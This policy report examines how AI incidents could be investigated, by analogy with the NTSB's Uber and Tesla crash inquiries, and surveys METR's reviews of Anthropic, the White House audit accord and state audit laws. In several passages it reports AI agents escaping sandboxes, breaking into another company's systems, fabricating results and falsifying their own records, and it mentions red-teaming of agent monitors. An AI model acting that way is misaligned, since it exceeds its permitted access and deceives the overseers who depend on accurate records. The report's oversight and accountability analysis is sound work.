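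At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the woman. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the system entered a one-second pause that Uber called "action suppression". Uber had added the pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car held off braking during that second to give the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but nothing alerted the operator. When the pause ended, the system could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

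The Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved the woman, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo stood to benefit from this result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

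### Safety culture and what changed

The board looked beyond the software and asked why Uber had been testing it on public roads, despite its known limitations, with so few safeguards. Uber's testing division employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely reviewed the footage. From the footage it did review, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine of them. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of this operator, who had driven the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, said in a separate statement that she had glanced at her phone 23 times in the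 three minutes before the crash.

The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The ranking is open to question, since most of the findings concern the company and the report describes such inattention as a typical effect of supervising automation. *Safety in the Skies*, by the policy institute RAND, had earlier urged the board to adopt a broader statement of causation. An AI investigator would face the same difficulty if it had to choose one probable cause from a model's behaviour, a badly configured sandbox and a manager's decision to continue a test.

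Uber stopped road testing the day after the crash. By the time it resumed, in December 2018, it had:

- removed the one-second pause and allowed hard braking to soften a crash
- changed the software to remember an object's movements after reclassifying it, and to expect that pedestrians might cross anywhere
- kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on
- put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that detect when the driver looks away
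- created a separate safety department.

In Uber's simulation, the new software started to brake more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. This was 11 months before the board published its report. Uber had also commissioned internal and external reviews, so the board does not deserve all the credit, but the board's investigators had been telling the company about problems as they found them.

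Governments responded more slowly. The board recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, require companies testing automated vehicles to submit safety self-assessments, which the agency would evaluate. It also advised Arizona to make developers apply for permission to test, noting that the state had taken no step towards such a process in the 20 months since the crash. NTSB (2019) asked NHTSA to respond within 90 days, and NHTSA (2020) replied on 6 March, just before the deadline. The board could track the reply and object to it, but could not impose the rule it wanted.

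### When a party breaks the rules

The party system lets the board investigate without employing an expert on every aircraft, but it relies on companies that may have caused the accident. After TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off New York in 1996, Boeing told the board that it had no studies proving or disproving the theory that fuel vapour had ignited. It later emerged that Boeing had a study of vapour combustion in the centre fuel tank of military 747s. The resulting criticism led the board to commission RAND's review. RAND considered the parties' knowledge indispensable and recommended strengthening the system rather than abolishing it.

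Five days after the Tempe crash in 2018, a Tesla Model X running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver. During the investigation, Tesla published data from the car and suggested that the driver had been inattentive. In April the board removed Tesla as a party to the investigation for releasing investigative information without clearance. Tesla maintained that it had withdrawn first because it objected to the restrictions on speaking publicly.

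Removal is a weak punishment for a company that would rather be free to speak. It also deprives the board of help from the engineers who know the product best. But the board still had its legal powers to obtain evidence, and it completed the investigation. OpenAI, by contrast, could have ended the METR and Redwood investigation by declining to supply more records.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

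The United States has already tried to copy the NTSB for computing with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022 within the Department of Homeland Security. The board brought together government officials and private security experts to review major cyber incidents. It was created by executive order rather than statute, and it had no subpoena power or full-time members.

Its best-known report, published in April 2024, examined how hackers linked to China had broken into Microsoft's email service the previous summer and read the mail of senior US officials. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, blamed a series of errors by Microsoft, and called the company's security culture inadequate. By questioning Microsoft repeatedly, the board also got it to correct a public explanation of how the hackers might have obtained a crucial signing key. The board had no compulsory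 powers, but Microsoft cooperated, and the resulting report was both harsh and useful.

In January 2025, the new administration dismissed the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was investigating the Chinese "Salt Typhoon" intrusions into US telephone companies, and its inquiry ended without a report. Microsoft's cooperation with the board suggests that a review board can sometimes manage without subpoenas, at least when the company sells to the government and wants to keep its trust. The dismissals are a stronger argument for creating an investigator by statute than the lack of subpoena power is. But a statute does not fully protect an investigator's members. In May 2025, President Trump also removed the NTSB's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended.

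### Proposals for an AI investigator

In 2016 Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He wanted independent overseers to review important systems before they were introduced, monitor them continuously while in use, and investigate failures. The NTSB mainly investigates failures, and most of the 2026 proposals also concentrate on investigation.

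Several calls for an investigation followed within days of OpenAI's disclosure. MeriTalk reports that on 30 July 2026 a coalition led by Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI, two advocacy groups, wrote to the Trump administration asking it to investigate the breach with the help of independent auditors. According to MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*, the letter also called for a rules-based process for assessing the risks of advanced AI. A day later, a larger group of organisations wrote to Congress in Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident and Strengthen Federal AI* (2026).

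METR had made a more technical proposal on 28 July. It had already documented 44 incidents across the major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping sandboxes or fabricating results. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*, METR wants companies to log all such incidents and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst. The researchers would examine which training had encouraged the behaviour, whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the company's planned fix would address the cause. They would rerun the models, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. They might also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR got much less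 than this at OpenAI, where the central model was unavailable and the effects of training were out of scope.

The proposal closest to the NTSB came in September from Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI. In *OpenAI models went rogue. We urgently need a better 'hugging face' investigation*, they asked Congress for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and hire outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, an investigation would begin only when clear triggers were met and would cover only the incident itself. A single agency would have priority, so that companies did not face several inquiries at once.

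| Proposal | What opens an inquiry | How investigators get evidence | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition letter, 30 July | The Hugging Face breach | Not specified | The Trump administration, with independent auditors |
| Public Citizen | The Hugging Face breach | Congress's existing powers | Congress |
| METR | A serious incident in a developer's log | Deep technical access, granted by the developer | Independent researchers, as leaders or reviewers |
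| Arnold and Llerena | Triggers defined in law | Subpoenas for documents and testimony | One federal body |

The two letters would produce an inquiry into a single event. METR's plan could start without legislation, but it needs the developer's consent. Arnold and Llerena's plan doesn't need that consent, but a subpoena for documents might not let investigators run a model and experiment on it. A law could combine the two plans by giving a public body both subpoena power and the technical access on METR's list.

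No US law establishes an AI equivalent of the NTSB. In July, members of the House proposed one bill that would let federal authorities halt AI models and another that would require accredited security audits, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Neither would create an accident investigator. A bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board, which appeared in November, comes closer. OpenAI has asked Congress to require written notice when a model circumvents security controls, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. Such a notice could be one trigger for an investigation, though a duty to notify is much less intrusive than an investigation.

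### How well the analogy holds

A plane crash is easy to recognize as an accident, but there is no agreed definition of an AI accident. If an agent escapes its sandbox and does nothing else, some people would call it an emergency and others a normal test result. An investigator would have too many cases to handle if the threshold for investigation were low, but would miss the warnings that come before a disaster if it were high.

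But the NTSB relies on a fixed definition mainly in aviation. It investigates only a tiny fraction of road crashes, choosing those that offer lessons. It can also act before anyone is hurt. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, whose cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. An AI body could similarly receive many reports and investigate a few. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) offers a possible way to rank them. It plots incidents by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits and how much it did to hide this. The scheme would also need to measure actual or potential harm, since even a minor deception can have serious consequences in a hospital or a power station. However, an investigator who can choose cases can come under pressure to avoid some of them.

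The developer must still notice the incident. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for break-ins and disclosed three. It found a fourth only in August, when it was gathering transcripts to share with METR and found a set that the first search had missed. The prospect of an outside investigation can therefore improve a company's own search.

Digital evidence is easier to handle than wreckage, since investigators can copy it and leave the original in use. But it is also easier to change, including by the system under investigation. OpenAI's agents, for example, falsified some of their own records. METR argued in its *Updates* in October that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure. A preservation rule for AI would have to cover the model as well as the logs, and require the developer to keep the model in a form that investigators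 can run.

The Tempe investigation suggests a further safeguard. Uber and Volvo were both parties to it, with separate data and different interests, and each had a reason to correct the other. Hugging Face could have filled this role in the OpenAI case, since it had its own logs of the attack and no reason to protect OpenAI. An AI investigator could routinely make the victim of an incident a party, and perhaps the cloud provider too.

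Secrecy is a harder problem. A report that explains how an agent escaped may help others repeat it, and the investigator's files would attract thieves and foreign governments. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models and, in a separate incident, probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Arnold and Llerena propose protecting some confidential information by statute. The NTSB handles trade secrets and export-controlled material under special rules, and lets parties warn users of a dangerous product before the final report is out. An AI body could likewise tell affected companies about a vulnerability first and publish the details once they had fixed it. It would need much better security than an agency that mostly examines vehicles. It would also need the power to decide for itself what to withhold, because developers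 could otherwise use security as an excuse to suppress embarrassing findings.

The NTSB's pace would also be a problem. The Tempe report took 20 months, and an AI developer may replace a model several times in that period. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower initial inquiries to establish the basic facts sooner. The NTSB can issue urgent recommendations before it finishes a case, and Uber fixed its software long before the final report. An AI investigator could publish a factual account within weeks and cover training and management, which take longer to investigate, in a second report, if the law let it keep its access after public attention faded.

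## Outside review by agreement at Anthropic and under the White House accord

A developer can let outsiders review its work periodically, not only after an accident. Anthropic is the best-documented example. METR published eight reports on the company between October 2025 and November 2026, including reviews of the risk reports in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models. In March 2026, a METR employee also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. All this work depended on Anthropic's consent. The White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies promised to bring in outside auditors, is also voluntary.

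### How METR measured the speed of Anthropic's research

AI models now help develop their successors. If this speeds up research enough, models could become dangerous faster than a company can make them safe, so Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for such acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to establish how much AI was already speeding up the company's research.

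The METR team had much more time than the investigators at OpenAI. According to a summary on the news site Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

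The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This figure is sensitive to the method. Other reasonable choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4. METR suggested that the number was lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The best models also get nearly everything right on these benchmarks, which makes further progress hard to see.

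METR concluded from the index, the interviews and other internal evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the conclusion to most of the METR staff who worked on it, so the team was not unanimous.

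The share of the acceleration due to AI is even less certain; METR guessed about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers at the company described early signs of such contributions.

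### The disagreement over the August risk report

On the same day, METR published a review of Anthropic's public statements on this subject from three months earlier. The August risk report stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read a private version, which was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, as Brinsa recounts. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall acceleration exceeded a factor of two. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

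The public sentence was arguably true, but it left out how close the estimate was and how unsure the company was about it. Outsiders could not have noticed the omission without the private report.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days after the review was published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's finding may have influenced the decision, but METR had no authority to require it.

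Reviewers who depend on a company's goodwill can evidently still criticise it in public. METR had also disagreed with Anthropic before the November review. In May, METR (2026) examined the same section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

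### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from both November documents. METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. In the assessment of research speed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

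Anthropic told METR that it wanted the details kept confidential because they could help rival developers move faster. This is a serious reason, because a report on the dangers of fast progress should not make progress faster. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and readers cannot tell which redactions served which purpose. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. That judgement was difficult because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

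Anthropic also changed the scope of the work midway through. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this check before METR had reached any conclusion. The split would show whether a company's spending matches what it says about safety. METR could do nothing about the decision except report it.

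The terms of review can vary considerably within one company. In a lighter review from October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report.

| METR's work | What METR saw | Anthropic's rights | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, 20 October | The internal risk report | To redact anything or veto publication | Nothing |
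| Review of the section on automated research, 5 November | The private risk report and extensive internal data | To redact non-public information | Some material, with any important redactions described in the text |
| Assessment of research speed, 5 November | Internal data and about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks | To redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence |

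The company made no changes to the review over which it had the strongest rights, probably because those reviewers had seen only a finished report and had few secrets to reveal. If so, better access will usually lead to more redaction, and a report without redactions may only mean that the reviewers did not see much.

### The access Anthropic offered in autumn 2026

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing down AI development and promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) followed on 18 September. Accenture is a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments deploy AI, and its specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They could observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and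 release them, and talk to staff directly. This would let them check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they could report incidents.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic admitted that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

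On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that METR's team had six members and could publish its conclusions without a company veto. These terms were better than those of the misalignment review. But three weeks later, the November assessment showed that the right to publish conclusions does not include the right to publish the evidence for them.

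Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in frontier models, including how tests of them can go wrong. It also wants them to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but its evaluation unit might still feel dependent on them. METR takes no fee, so it does not have this problem, but it does depend on Anthropic operationally because it can't study the company's internal research unless Anthropic grants it access.

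Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), published in the online law and policy journal Just Security, questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) similarly asked how to ensure that such access produces useful results. The dropped compute check gives some support to these doubts. Employee-like access lets an evaluator see a great deal, but Anthropic still decides which questions the evaluator may pursue.

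### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extends outside review to more companies. The six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft are not among them. The accord is separate from the federal government's confidential framework for testing models before release. It has four main commitments:

1. An internal team monitors the risks of the company's models and addresses those it finds.
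2. The company establishes internal controls.
3. Outside auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the findings and the company's response.

The accord set no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Ashley Gold of Semafor reported the deadlines on 3 December, citing an administration official, and the White House published them that evening. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the companies agreed to:

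| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up the internal monitoring team |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance |

The deadlines are in an odd order, because each company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to have the standards that the auditor would presumably check. The standards are also internal, so a company could write undemanding ones and pass. The promise about the board committee is weaker still, since the companies only "aim" to hold the meeting.

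The auditors have no fixed finish date, and the December timetable does not specify what they must publish, so a company could meet every deadline without the public learning what its auditor found. The pledges are voluntary, so a company that missed one would face no legal penalty, only embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure.

The accord also does not define who counts as an auditor or what makes one independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, published methods and independent checks on assessment quality. Her company sells accredited AI assurance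 and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation, but the gaps she describes are real. She also warns that smaller developers may be unable to afford a very expensive process.

Safety audits face a more basic difficulty at present. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general to verify or disprove. An auditor cannot test a statement as indefinite as "our models are safe". Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, would rather have outsiders investigate the major questions about risk and publish new evidence than certify the companies' existing statements. The accord does not call for precise claims or published evidence.

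### Grading the arrangements by AI Assurance Level

The four AI Assurance Levels offer a way to compare these arrangements. They set out what auditors would need for each degree of confidence. The scale comes from the paper by Brundage and colleagues, which starts from the observation that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. The lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes the auditing of frontier developers.

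- AAL-1 is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. The auditors see some non-public information but rely heavily on what the company provides, so they are better placed to catch a mistake than a lie.
- AAL-2 requires deeper access and more time, so that the auditors can check more of the company's statements for themselves. It is a realistic near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
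- AAL-3 leaves much less to trust and would make deception considerably harder, but could not exclude it.
- AAL-4 replaces the periodic visit with continuous verification, and would let auditors rule out materially significant deception. It might be strong enough to support a treaty between countries that distrust each other.

The grades below are this report's own, not those of Brundage and colleagues, who published the scale in January 2026. The misalignment review of October 2026 reaches AAL-1 at most, because the reviewers worked from a single document that the company had written. The assessment of research speed lies between AAL-1 and AAL-2. It drew on eleven weeks of interviews and internal data, which goes well beyond checking the company's paperwork, and METR found a public statement that the private evidence did not fully support. But Anthropic could withdraw a subject from the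 review, and little in the published procedure would have exposed a company that set out to deceive. METR acknowledged this weakness in its October 2025 review of Anthropic's first sabotage risk report, writing that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

METR's published work at OpenAI on the Hugging Face incident would get a similar grade. METR had less time and a narrower scope, but it tested more thoroughly whether the records were complete.

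The accord does not correspond to a single AAL, because it does not specify the auditors' access, how long they stay or what they may test. A signatory could keep its promise with an AAL-2 audit or with something below AAL-1.

### The dispute over the evaluators

Few organisations can do this work. METR has piloted risk assessments with Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect reviews across much of the industry. The timetable the White House published on 3 December gives six companies only until the end of the month to hire a reviewer. Money is less of an obstacle than it was, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but training people takes longer. Large professional firms have plenty of staff, and Desai thinks that they and the technical evaluators need each other. Assessing a whole company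 requires both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how attackers might exploit them, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance and internal controls.

The evaluators' closeness to the companies causes more suspicion. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported widespread questions about the field's independence and the state of its science. Accenture's fees are an obvious concern, and an experiment with pollution auditors in India has tested how much it matters who pays. But job prospects can create a conflict of interest even without fees. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. It also acknowledged, as it had after the OpenAI investigation, that criticism could affect its future access.

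These disclosures help, but they don't remove the incentive. METR's record is a better defence, because METR rejected the reasoning in the February risk report, questioned a central statement in the August one, and told readers that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence.

Another objection is that many evaluators share an intellectual background. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under human control. Cotra previously worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has long treated AI catastrophe as a priority. Critics worry that people with this background will overstate extreme risks and neglect ordinary harms. The November review is evidence against a simple bias towards alarm, since METR agreed with Anthropic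 that the catastrophic risk was low. The worry about neglected harms remains, because a shared outlook also affects which questions evaluators ask.

Cotra's proposed remedy is to publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Scientists outside the industry could then review it with different assumptions and less to gain from rapid progress. They could also tell which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies. She thinks the Hugging Face report came fairly close to this standard, and that a careful reader could interpret it about as well as she could. The assessment of Anthropic's research speed fell well short, because outsiders can examine METR's benchmark analysis but cannot check how METR weighed the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

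## Laws and bills that require audits of AI developers

Illinois was the first US state to make large AI developers hire an outside auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The bill had passed the state House by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin a year later. Its drafters borrowed much of the text from California's and New York's laws, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) found no counterpart to the audit requirement in either.

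### What the Illinois act requires

The audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and that together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. California uses the same two thresholds. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only two companies publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI had passed both. More companies have probably done so since, but outsiders often have to estimate how much computing power a developer has used.

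The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which requires each large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a set of written rules for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it handles the risks of models it uses only internally. The act sets no minimum standards for any of these, so a company that promises little will find the audit easier to pass.

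The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. An auditor would therefore have grounds to compare public claims with internal evidence, as METR did with Anthropic's August risk report. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the company reported every incident it should have. Incidents would come up only indirectly, because the framework has to describe how the company identifies and responds to them.

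The company chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, though the act does not define "financial interest". The auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Illinois does not license these auditors, and there are few generally accepted standards for auditing frontier AI.

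Auditors are entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act. The company may require them to read the materials on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. The act does not mention interviews with staff, although Maurice Chiodo advises that auditors primarily need access to people. It also does not mention a right to run a model. An auditor could argue that "materials" includes the model, but a company could dispute this.

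The auditor's report must contain:

- a statement on whether the company has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommended improvements
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
- the names of the audit staff, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed
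- the lead auditor's signature.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. It must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years.

The company also sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the redactions still apply if either asks for access. Another clause exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so the legislature evidently expected officials to obtain some. The act does not specify how they would do so, and it creates no power of inspection, though the Attorney General may be able to demand documents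 under other laws.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include a company failing to have an audit, failing to report a critical safety incident, and failing to follow its own framework. For the smallest company subject to the audit requirement, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Publicity and the risk of losing customers may influence companies more than the fines. Still, the requirement is binding, unlike the pledges in the White House accord.

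### One developer's year under the act

Suppose that a private company called Lakeshore trained a model above the computing threshold and had revenues of $2 billion in 2027. By January 2028 it has filed a disclosure statement naming its main owners and paid its share of the cost of administering the act. It publishes a framework in which it promises that a safety team will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before staff use the model widely. It also hires an auditor, which the act requires it to do every year, but the act sets no date for finishing the audit.

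Lakeshore sends the emergency agency a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use every three months, unless it has notified the state of another reasonable schedule. In May, managers give several hundred engineers a new model before the safety team has finished testing it. A member of the team reports this through the anonymous internal channel that the act requires. Lakeshore must update her every month on its response, and inform its officers and directors at least once a quarter. She may also go to the Attorney General, and Lakeshore may not punish her for it.

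In August, Lakeshore releases the model with a transparency report, which summarises its risk assessments and how much outside evaluators were involved. The auditors arrive in September, compare the dates of the safety tests with the records of who had access to the model, and discover what happened in May. They can do this only if Lakeshore has kept those records. The act requires the company to keep audit reports and the unredacted versions of published documents, but not technical logs.

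Lakeshore receives the audit report on 15 October and has until 14 November to publish it. It redacts the details of the biological tests, citing public safety. The finding that Lakeshore broke its own framework probably stays in, because a company cannot redact a finding just because it is embarrassing. The Attorney General may then sue for up to $1 million, or may decide that Lakeshore does not deserve a penalty because it has since fixed the problem.

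If one of Lakeshore's agents had broken into another company in July without injuring anyone, Lakeshore might not have had to report the break-in under the act, for the same reasons that OpenAI might not have had to report the Hugging Face attack. The break-in would not have triggered a special audit either. The auditors who came in September could have examined it as a possible breach of the framework, because the framework must cover models that circumvent oversight. By then, two months would have passed, and nobody outside the company would have secured the evidence.

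### What California, New York and Virginia chose

| Measure | Signed or enacted | Main dates | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protection |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Disclosure, incident reports and a state oversight office |
| Virginia HB 797 | 2026 | Possible licensing bill in early 2027 | A study of how to license auditors |
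| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | A compulsory yearly audit |
| California SB 813 | 9 September 2026 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | State recognition of expert auditors |
| California AB 1405 | 9 September 2026 | Registry due by 1 January 2029 | Compulsory registration of auditors |

California's SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), was the model for the Illinois framework. Large developers must publish their rules, follow them and describe how they use outside assessors, but they do not have to hire any. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, compared with 72 hours in Illinois. Both states require a report to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or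 serious injury. The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public will mostly learn about them from anonymised annual summaries starting in 2027.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards and empowering the government to verify their claims. So far California has made more progress on letting companies design safeguards than on verifying their claims. The report concludes that the state still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

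California's two laws of September 2026 prepare for audits of AI developers but do not require them. SB 813 creates "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria for recognising IVOs by 1 January 2028, after consulting working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and safety experts. The agency must consider applicants' technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess, and develop procedures for suspending an IVO for misconduct, misleading statements or poor cybersecurity.

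The law states that no developer has to hire an IVO. A company might still want one because, if someone sues it over harm from an AI system, an audit under the recognised standards counts as relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case. This limit is sensible, since an audit that conferred immunity would give companies a strong reason to look for a lenient auditor.

AB 1405 regulates a wider group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" audit in California without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). These audits assess the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for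 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, which is much weaker than the cooling-off period that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

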